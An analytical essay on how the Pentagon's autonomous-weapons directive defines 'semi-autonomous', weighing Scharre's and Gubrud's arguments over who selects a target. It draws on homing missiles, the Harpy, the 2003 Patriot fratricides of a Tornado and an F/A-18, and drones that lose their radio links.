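The label "semi-autonomous" determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets inside the Pentagon. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area.

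A purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from both reviews, even if its targets are people. It still has to go through testing and a legal review, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That last requirement also applies to autonomous weapons, so meeting it doesn't show that a person selected the target.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Since 2023 this exemption has also covered the defense of uncrewed vehicles. Scharre notes that the department could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without the special approval it would previously have needed. The remaining exemption is for non-lethal weapons used against equipment, such as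 some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption for local defence covers supervised autonomous weapons, which need an exemption because no operator selects each target. Human Rights Watch, in its critique of the 2023 text, mistakenly describes it as covering "semi-autonomous systems".

According to Scharre, the purchasing process before 2023 did not require officials to consider whether a weapon needed the senior review. If a weapon is exempt, they must now record the reason in writing, once before development and again before fielding. The department also added the flow chart and a working group to advise on doubtful cases. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found the longer text helpful, and that the text imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

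The public cannot check how officials apply the label. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That could mean the department was building no weapons that needed the review, or that officials had found an exemption for each one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes the department's repeated refusals to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed.

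The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive named three officials who could request a waiver, apparently together. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request one. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the defense secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

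### Drones that take orders from software

The pending revision could extend the definitions to software that directs weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the department still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. They want the term to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs one from elsewhere.

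Their proposal addresses a gap. Suppose a program on a distant server picks out a vehicle and sends its position to a simple drone, which flies there and explodes. The drone doesn't look autonomous by itself, because it hasn't selected anything. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because an operator must be a person and no person selected the vehicle. If the drone and the server together make up one weapon system, that system is plainly autonomous. If they don't, the directive may not cover the server at all, because the Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The department refers readers to its general military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

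Bondar and Mande's definition would bring the program under the directive wherever it ran. The program would still pause at the limits of time and area, and the definition would not by itself put a person back into the decision.

### Where the two meanings part

The pause sense and the Pentagon sense depend on separate facts about a weapon, so four combinations are possible. The "pause" row below includes any stop for human input, whatever the input is for.

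| | An operator selected the target | No operator selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon pauses for a person | An Altius drone whose operator makes the final call | A hypothetical radar-hunting drone that stops when its time runs out, until an operator grants more |
| The weapon does not pause | A HARM missile fired at a radar that somebody has located | A Harpy drone on patrol |

The Altius is semi-autonomous in both senses when people use it as Anduril's chief executive described, and the Harpy is semi-autonomous in neither. The hypothetical drone is semi-autonomous only in the pause sense, and the HARM missile only in the Pentagon sense.

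If the hypothetical drone's designers moved the pause so that it stopped after finding a radar and waited for approval to attack that radar, the person who approved would be selecting the target. The drone would then also be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, as would any weapon that needs approval before every attack on an individual target, provided that each approval covers only that target.

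A weapon doesn't have to pause for human input to meet the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous, which requires only that an operator select the target. The crew that fires a HARM has chosen a radar, and the missile then flies on without pausing for further input.

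## Choosing the target before launch

Scharre argues that a person who picks the target before firing is still "in the loop" for the decision about what to attack, even if the weapon never pauses afterwards. He defends the claim with the example of an air-to-air missile that has not detected any target at launch, though this example seems to count against it.

### A pilot's choice of aircraft

Scharre's pilot is attacking aircraft too far away to see, with a homing missile that will lock on only after launch. His argument has five steps:

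1. Selecting a target means deciding to attack a particular aircraft or a particular group of aircraft.
2. The pilot makes that decision before launch.
3. The missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and attacks an aircraft in view that fits its parameters.
4. The pilot has planned the launch so that the only aircraft in view at that moment are ones the pilot has decided to attack.
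5. The missile therefore attacks only aircraft that the pilot selected, and a person is in the loop for target selection even though nobody can recall the missile.

The argument depends heavily on the pilot's control over what the seeker will detect. If the pilot picks one bomber and a similar one strays into view, the missile may home in on either. Pilots use tactics to prevent this, so whether a person really selected the target depends on the pilot's skill and how crowded the sky is, as well as on the missile.

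Scharre and Horowitz explain that the tactics usually work because a crew launches a homing weapon in a particular direction, the weapon's seeker covers a limited area, and the weapon can't wait for a target to appear. In remarks to the UN talks in April 2015, which the think tank CNAS (2015) published, Scharre concluded that people still control which targets a homing missile destroys, because they launch it at a specific one.

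Scharre has also compared homing munitions to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes the comparison when discussing fire-and-forget weapons such as the American AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The dog chases the suspect its handler picked, but it may bite the wrong person if two people are running. The handler can at least try to call it back.

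Even if every step of the argument is correct, its conclusion applies only to target selection. Scharre accepts that the missile is "autonomous" in the sense that the pilot cannot control it after firing it.

### Vehicles in view and radars in an area

The CBU-105, which Scharre calls by its generic name, the sensor fuzed weapon, is a harder case. The bomb releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition has an infrared sensor and fires an armour-piercing charge when it detects a hot object underneath.

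The pilot selects a group of vehicles, and each submunition selects a vehicle within it. Robert Work writes in his report for CNAS (2021) that each submunition in weapons of this kind "selects and engages a specific target in the group". Scharre regards the pilot's selection as the one that counts, because the pilot knows which vehicles are under attack and can judge whether they are appropriate targets.

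Choosing a group is reasonable when the pilot wants to destroy every vehicle in it. But suppose an ambulance is in the middle of the column. Its engine is hot too, and the pilot cannot use this weapon to attack the tanks and spare the ambulance. The pilot can only accept or reject the whole group, so choosing it is sound only if the pilot has looked at every vehicle in it.

A Harpy's operator knows much less at launch, sending the drone to an area where there are probably enemy radars without knowing which radars it will find or whether there are any. The Harpy's seeker may be no different from an ordinary anti-radar missile's, so Scharre distinguishes the two weapons by how people intend to use them and what the operator decides at launch. Unlike the pilot with the sensor fuzed weapon, who has decided to attack particular vehicles, the Harpy's operator has decided to attack whatever radars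 match.

Scharre and Horowitz tie this difference in what operators know to properties of the weapon that an engineer can measure. That is a stronger basis for classifying weapons than the operators' knowledge alone. A homing missile is in the air too briefly to search, so its crew must know of a specific target before launch or waste the missile, but a Harpy's operator doesn't need to know of one. On this account, a person has to select the missile's target because the missile has short endurance and a narrow view.

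A missile's category also depends on the information available to the crew. One example is the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in service during the 1980s. The US Navy meant to fire it at Soviet ships beyond the horizon, where it would search for them. According to Scharre, officers recall that the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s because nobody was sure how to use it. Ships had no good way of finding out where to send it. Scharre remarks that if they had been able to locate the Soviet ships, the missile would have been a homing missile and not a wide-area hunter.

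Homing torpedoes can also be launched with or without a person choosing the target. When a submarine crew finds a ship and fires a torpedo at it, the crew has selected the target. Russia and China also have a sea mine, the PMK-2, that releases a torpedo when a vessel passes, and the torpedo homes in on a ship nobody chose. Scharre counts the PMK-2 and the Harpy among the few weapons that select their own targets.

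### What the seeker decides

The physicist Mark Gubrud thinks the distinction is unsound. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) describes an anti-ship missile approaching a ship it has not detected before. The missile's antenna collects radar signals and its lens focuses infrared light on a sensor. Both signals vary with the angle of view, and weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade them. Software compares the signals with a database and produces a score for a "criteria match". If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks.

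The people who set the threshold can make it high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything. There will always be some chance that it mistakes a cruise liner for a cruiser. Gubrud concludes that the machine makes a lethal decision at this point, under uncertainty, regardless of what a distant person decided earlier. The missile can only aim at a pattern of signals, which may not come from the enemy warship that the person selected.

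Gubrud thinks the word "intended" in the Pentagon's definition obscures this. If a missile hits the right ship, officials can say that it carried out the operator's intention. Gubrud answers that a weapon operating without further human intervention is autonomous, and that success doesn't make it semi-autonomous: "It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." He calls this approach "autonomy without mystery". It makes classification simple, because an inspector needs to know only whether the weapon can complete an engagement without further human action.

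In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) also looks at what happens inside the machine. Her proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system includes acting on "conclusions derived from gathered information". A seeker arguably does this when it processes radar returns and determines that they match its target.

The Pentagon's wording gives Gubrud some support. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) opens by applying its policy to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "including guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that an operator has selected the target. Either the department uses "selection" loosely in the opening, or it accepts that some guided munitions select targets in a sense the definition does not cover.

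Gubrud worries more that the semi-autonomous category can grow. An operator may select a target before the weapon starts to look for it, so a semi-autonomous weapon can go on what he calls a hunting mission. His example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was then preparing to produce. In a company video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out its target from other ships nearby, and plans its final approach to get past the defences, all without contact with any human decision-maker. Gubrud asked officials at a robotics event in December 2013 whether the missile was autonomous and got no answer. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

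The argument about the pilot and the seeker's view doesn't apply to the anti-ship missile in the video. The pilot makes sure that only the chosen aircraft is in view, so a seeker that can barely tell one aircraft from another is good enough. The anti-ship missile has several ships in view, and its software has to pick out the right one. A person may still have chosen the ship, but whether the missile attacks that ship depends on how well the software can recognise it.

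Gubrud adds that if a human only has to name the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. A machine that could cross a continent, question witnesses and hunt down one named person would be pursuing an individual target that a human had selected. The definition does not limit how far the machine may travel or how much it may work out for itself along the way.

### Would every homing missile be autonomous?

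Scharre and Horowitz reply that Gubrud's reasoning leads to an absurd result. If a seeker selects targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and the current debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". People who worry about autonomous weapons mostly mean weapons that don't exist yet, so Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition covering many existing weapons has almost certainly missed what is new.

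Scharre makes a similar complaint about the "minimum necessary standards" that ICRAC, the arms-control group chaired by Sharkey, put forward in 2014. The group wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and the means to react to changes and quickly call off the attack. Scharre says that, read strictly, these standards would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. A crew that has released a stone over a city wall can't see where it will land or call it back.

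He and Horowitz also think a ban this wide would do harm. In Politico (2014), they argued that some activists blur the line between "killer robots" and precision-guided munitions, which have dramatically reduced civilian casualties. A missile that corrects its aim is more likely than an unguided bomb to hit the target its crew chose. Removing its seeker to preserve human control would give the crew less control over who dies.

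That is a strong argument against banning homing missiles, but it doesn't settle what to call them. Gubrud accepts that many existing missiles are autonomous by his test and does not propose to ban them all. A treaty could exempt old weapons, as a rule against guns might exempt antiques, but he would prefer one that lists and describes the permitted kinds. The treaty could leave out missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, and automated defences against incoming munitions could remain legal with human supervision and a limited range. He would ban outright missiles that search for their targets, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile.

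Under his method, negotiators drawing up the list would still need to explain why an air-to-air missile is permitted and an anti-ship missile is not. They would probably compare how long each weapon searches, how wide an area it covers and how much it determines without human input. Scharre and Horowitz use the first two criteria to distinguish homing missiles from the Harpy. The practical disagreement is narrower than the dispute over words suggests. It mainly concerns weapons such as the anti-ship missile, which search for a target that a person has already named.

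### Choosing a ship and recognising it

Scharre and Horowitz also reply that a person did judge these particular targets. Someone who fires a homing missile has decided to sink a specific ship, whereas a Harpy can be launched without a decision about any specific radar. Under their rewrite of the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon counts as autonomous if it is intended to attack any target that no person has specifically decided to attack. They also suggested replacing the word "autonomous" with "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as names for the two kinds of weapon. These names have the advantage of not implying that the weapon stops and waits for human input.

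They avoid using the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, to keep out questions about machine intelligence and free will. Gubrud finds this artificial, since engineers routinely say that machines make decisions. This disagreement does not need to be settled. An attack on a chosen ship involves a judgement that the ship should be attacked, and later a finding that the object ahead is that ship. A person can make the judgement hours before launch, weighing the ship's military value against the danger to civilians. After launch, only the missile can make the finding. If the finding is wrong, the missile sinks a ship that no person has assessed.

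A decision before launch can therefore count as selecting the target if the person knew enough to make it and the weapon attacks what they chose, either because it is aimed narrowly or because it recognizes targets well. The Harpy doesn't meet these conditions because nobody chooses a particular radar. An anti-ship missile that often confused one ship with another wouldn't meet them either, even if someone had chosen a ship.

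Horowitz and Scharre (2015) write in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. All of these conditions could be met before a pilot fires, and none requires a pause afterwards.

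A person who chooses a target before launch may not know what is around it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a pilot who fires a radar-homing missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. Nobody supervises the missile after launch. It could hit the radar the pilot chose, but the pilot might not know that the radar is on the roof of a school or a hospital. The speaker presents this as the status quo, not a futuristic danger.

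Some lawyers would count even earlier and broader decisions. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, argue that humans are never really "out of the loop", because people decide what limits to program into a weapon and when and where to launch it. The law of war requires judgements about civilian harm and military advantage, and a commander can make them at that stage.

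This is a good answer to the objection that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but it is too broad as an account of the loop. Somebody programs and launches the Harpy too, so its operator would be in the loop along with the fighter pilot, and the phrase could no longer distinguish the two. Schmitt and Thurnher also describe semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific targets or categories of targets" that a human selects. "Categories" would include the Harpy, whose makers and users choose a category of radar, but the Pentagon's 2023 text rules out that reading.

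Their more useful point is that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They mention a weapon programmed with a "pattern of life" analysis, a study of how people normally move around an area. People may have changed their habits by the time the weapon attacks.

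### A formation that scatters

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches drones 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Noah Tan, who wrote the article, thinks that letting the swarm search for the tanks individually would arguably "break the chain of human judgment" behind the original choice of target.

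Suppose each tank sets off right after the sighting and can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. When the brigade launches the swarm 20 minutes later, the tank may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres, and it can go farther while the drones are on their way. One minute after the sighting, it could have gone only half a kilometre, and the area would be about 0.8 square kilometres. A delay 20 times longer makes the area 400 times larger, because the area grows with the square of the time.

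A larger area matters because it may contain other tanks. Suppose the formation has ten tanks and the surrounding country has, on average, one other tank of the same model per ten square kilometres.

| Time since the sighting | Farthest a tank could have gone | Area it could be in | Other tanks expected there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 0.8 sq km | 0.08 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 sq km | 2 |
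| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 31 |

After one minute, almost any matching tank in the area is one the brigade chose. After 20 minutes, the area holds the ten chosen tanks and about 31 other matching tanks. If the drones attacked them at random, only about one attack in four would hit a chosen tank. The brigade ordered an attack on a specific group, but the swarm is now carrying out something close to an order to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres, which is how an operator uses a Harpy.

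These figures are upper limits for each delay, because rivers, woods and bad roads would keep real tanks from spreading so far, and the drones would presumably start looking near the last known position. The other tanks may also be lawful targets, but nobody in the brigade has looked at them. One may be standing beside a clinic, its crew may be trying to surrender, or it may belong to the brigade's own side. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use versions of the Soviet T-72.

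There is no exact minute at which the tanks stop being selected, but the brigade could set a cutoff by limiting the area it lets the swarm search. If it allowed 20 square kilometres, a sighting would be too old to act on after about five minutes. The right limit would depend on the target's speed and on how many similar objects are nearby. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 40 seconds, so a pilot's choice of a target aircraft can become outdated much faster than a choice of tanks, unless the sky is otherwise empty. A bridge doesn't move, so a crew that fires a cruise missile at one can be confident hours later that the missile will hit the same bridge, although the crew can't know who will be crossing.

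The brigade could also keep its choice of targets valid for longer. If the reconnaissance aircraft had followed each tank as the formation broke up and sent the drones new positions, the delay would hardly have mattered. Scharre and Horowitz suggest that future weapons may be able to recognise an individual vehicle by a unique signature. A drone that could do so reliably could search the whole 314 square kilometres and attack only tanks the brigade had picked, but recognising a tank would not reveal whether it had parked beside the clinic.

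For weapons that automate most but not all of an attack, Gubrud proposes that an accountable operator might have to decide, by deliberate action, whether sensor data show a previously selected target or a valid new one. The weapon would keep an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it, so that inspectors could check that a human made the decision. If this rule applied to the swarm, each drone that found a tank would have to show it to an operator and wait for confirmation before attacking, so a drone that couldn't reach an operator couldn't attack.

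## Weapons that can wait but need not

Gubrud's rule would build a pause into every attack. Many weapons in service can pause for approval, but their crews can switch the pause off. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems have supervised autonomous modes, meant for incoming attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. Some armed drones can pause for approval only through a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The label "semi-autonomous" describes how such a weapon is currently set up, which can change in a moment.

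### Two modes on one launcher

Patriot, an American land-based air defence system, uses radar and software to find, track and classify objects. A switch sets whether it waits for approval before firing. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among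 aircraft that may be friendly, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that they had good reason, because shooting down a ballistic missile is too quick and complicated for a person to take part in each step. But after the war the Army trusted the automatic mode too much, and he could not persuade it to be more careful. Upgrades had given Patriot some ability to hit ballistic missiles, but the automatic mode had been there from the start, and the Army had changed its mind about when to use it.

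Aegis, the American ship-defence system, offers a similar choice. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, describes an ordinary sequence in which operators select a weapon and the software calculates the timing and the point of interception. Crews can also write rules in advance for when the software acts by itself. Work notes that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, another shipboard system, the Ship Self-Defense System, either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons.

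You can't always tell from a mode's name whether a weapon can fire. In a Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, the ship's fire-control system may be set to engage automatically "at command discretion". According to a note on the same slide, the ship still can't shoot in that posture until operators take further action. Whether a person has to approve a shot depends on the combination of settings.

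Official assurances can be ambiguous in the same way. In November 2014 the British government told the House of Lords that a human must authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes this answer and also describes Phalanx's automatic mode. Both could be accurate if "authorise" means switching the gun to automatic, but then one authorisation would cover every shot until somebody switched it back.

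### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched.

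The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq instead. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

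The UK Ministry of Defence did not say in its summary which mode the Patriot was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator authorised the engagement. However, the Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol during the war was "largely automatic". Hawley writes that a change in procedure after this incident let the system "remain" in automatic mode, so some batteries had evidently been using it already. For the battery that hit the Tornado, semi-automatic still seems more likely, since the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile and treated the launch as their decision.

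If so, the consent gate worked as designed and two people still died. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator who froze in semi-automatic mode would have saved the aircraft, whereas in automatic mode the system would probably have shot it down. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that at machine speed, a requirement for approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit. The time pressure is real, and a hurried approval may be worth very little, but the comparison goes too far because an operator who gives no answer at a consent gate still prevents the shot.

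The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement. Central Command found no negligence. The British inquiry put more weight on the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had less information as a result. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system "was operating in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily have misread as meaning that the computer had fired by itself.

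### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, crews left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This improvised arrangement was a consent gate, because no missile could launch until somebody switched a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

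On this account, the officer thought he would make another decision before the weapon fired. He either didn't know or had forgotten in the rush that, after his order, it would fire without further approval unless someone vetoed it in time, so no one who understood the order's effect had decided to fire.

Central Command instead found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. In this account, people chose to fire at something they had misidentified, whereas in Hawley's they had a false track on their screens and fired without meaning to.

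The two versions of the order may differ less than they appear to, because in automatic mode an order to bring launchers to ready had the effect of an order to launch. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what the radars had detected. Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's account explains how a missile fired at a much faster target hit a jet. But he published it 14 years later, and it includes his own judgement of what the launch crew knew.

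An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

The Air Force then barred Patriot from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The new pause was a rule that required approval from another service. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

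There was a case for the automatic mode. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed better communications with headquarters and better identification software among the improvements to Patriot.

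Scharre points out that operators also limited the damage by quickly regaining control of Patriot and halting it after it went wrong. A version that nobody could stop might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, especially since the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown could easily have recurred. This is a good argument for letting operators intervene at any time, but that doesn't require a pause before the first shot, which killed people in both cases.

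A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was sailing with and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, following a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Houthi forces in Yemen had also just answered the ships' first strikes with a volley of drones and cruise missiles. Knowing that the cruiser carried Aegis doesn't tell us how much its crew had left to the software that night.

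### Drones that lose their operators

A Patriot crew sits close to its launchers, but a drone's operator may be many kilometres away, and the drone can wait for an answer only if a radio link can carry one. According to CSIS, most of today's uncrewed systems become useless without their link, falling out of the sky or drifting off course. Three to six people may work on a single strike by a small piloted drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They are in the loop because the drone can't carry out the strike without them.

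Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones act without waiting for human input. Designers can program a drone to respond to a lost radio link by aborting, continuing to a target a person has already chosen, or searching for a target itself. That choice matters more to whether a human is in the loop than how the drone behaves while the link works.

Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 that could continue to the selected target after losing the link to the operator. The operator can then no longer call off the dive, but the drone is still attacking the target the operator chose. It would therefore remain semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even though it no longer waits for human input.

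The quadcopters in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb seem to have worked similarly. Operators selected the final target groups, and drones that lost the signal could still adjust their flight paths and detonate on impact. It is less clear what a drone would have done if it had lost contact before an operator selected any targets. The software could prioritise targets and might have been able to pick one, but that doesn't show that Ukraine allowed it to.

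Anduril's Altius is harder to classify, because the company's marketing describes the operator as "on the loop" while its chief executive says the operator makes the final call. The two arrangements might look the same from outside while the link works and the operator is paying attention. If the link fails just after the drone has found a target, a drone that needs the operator's approval should hold, while a supervised one could attack. Just Security doesn't report which an Altius would do, so the public evidence that it needs approval is one executive's description of normal use.

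The most disputed case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and said the drones engaged targets without a data connection to an operator. This led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

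The lack of a data connection doesn't show whether the Kargu-2 selected its own targets in Libya. A Switchblade that has lost its link also attacks without a connection, but somebody has chosen its target. To show that the Kargu-2 selected its own, an investigator would need to know what its operators had seen and chosen before they lost contact, or that they had launched it without choosing anything. STM's description of how customers are meant to use the drone isn't enough either, because the forces in Libya may have used it differently.

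Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects its own targets even where radio control is impossible, which makes it the strongest candidate for a drone that searches for a new target. Losing the radio link changes little for such a drone because it wasn't pausing for operator input.

Even here the evidence is second-hand, from Ukrainian intelligence. CSIS is also inconsistent. It says in its 2026 paper that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. CSIS may be using a higher standard in the first passage, which describes a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. Under the Pentagon's much looser definition, a drone that follows a route somebody else planned would be autonomous as long as it selected and attacked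 a target by itself at the end.

### Capability, intention and use

These disagreements arise partly because some people judge a weapon by what it can do, others by what its makers or owners intend, and others by how a crew used it in a particular attack. The table applies the Pentagon's terms on each basis.

| | What it can do | What people intended | How it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado shootdown | Autonomous, with supervision | Either, depending on the mode | Probably semi-autonomous |
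| Patriot, F/A-18 shootdown | Autonomous, with supervision | Semi-autonomous, since commanders wanted a second look | Autonomous according to Hawley, semi-autonomous according to Central Command |
| Altius | Autonomous, reportedly | Supervised in the marketing, semi-autonomous according to the chief executive | Semi-autonomous, reportedly |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Semi-autonomous, according to STM | Disputed |
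| V2U | Autonomous, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Apparently autonomous | Autonomous, reportedly |

Classifying weapons by capability doesn't depend on promises about how they will be used. An army can change its orders quickly, as the US Army did with Patriot's automatic mode, and an enemy planning for war has to assume that it will. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) uses this approach, grouping Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot with the Harpy drone because each can select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions.

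The objection to defining autonomy by capability is that it makes the label very broad. A Patriot whose crew approves every shot would count as autonomous as long as it could be switched to automatic mode. Capability can also change, since a software update can add target recognition to a drone built without it. And a weapon may be able to select targets, but only badly. Patriot could always fire at aircraft by itself, but Hawley's early studies found that it should not do so.

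Classifying a weapon by its intended use fits military practice, because armed forces write requirements, train crews and set rules for a particular way of fighting. Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act by itself. It would be odd to ignore these choices because the weapon also has a mode that nobody plans to use.

But the people who build, sell and use a weapon may intend different things. STM's instructions, for instance, don't bind a Libyan commander. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a company might stress the operator's final decision to one customer and the drone's independence to another. Even a sincere intention can fail. In the F/A-18 case, commanders put the launchers on standby specifically to get a second look, but by Hawley's account they didn't get one.

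Only the record of a particular attack can show whether a person decided on it. Patriot systems shot down two aircraft within eleven days, possibly in different modes, and a single label for Patriot would hide any such difference. But the record of an attack comes too late for anyone deciding whether to buy a weapon or allow it into service, and armed forces seldom publish such records. More than two decades after the F/A-18 shootdown, the published accounts still disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch.

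Capability is therefore the best basis for deciding which weapons need close examination in advance. The Pentagon partly follows this approach by requiring the autonomous-weapon approval for any weapon with an intended autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies. A report on an attack should classify the weapon by how it was used, and name the mode and the person who approved the shot. Intention matters most when capability and use differ, because it helps show whether a crew broke its orders, misunderstood its weapon or did what its commanders wanted.

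### Checking a pause that a setting can remove

An outsider who watches a demonstration sees only the mode used that day. *Meaning-less Human Control* acknowledges this problem in its catalogue, because many capabilities of air defence systems are secret and researchers cannot be sure what a system does unless they have watched its testing or helped to operate it. A photograph or an inspection of a launcher wouldn't help much, because the launcher is the same in both modes.

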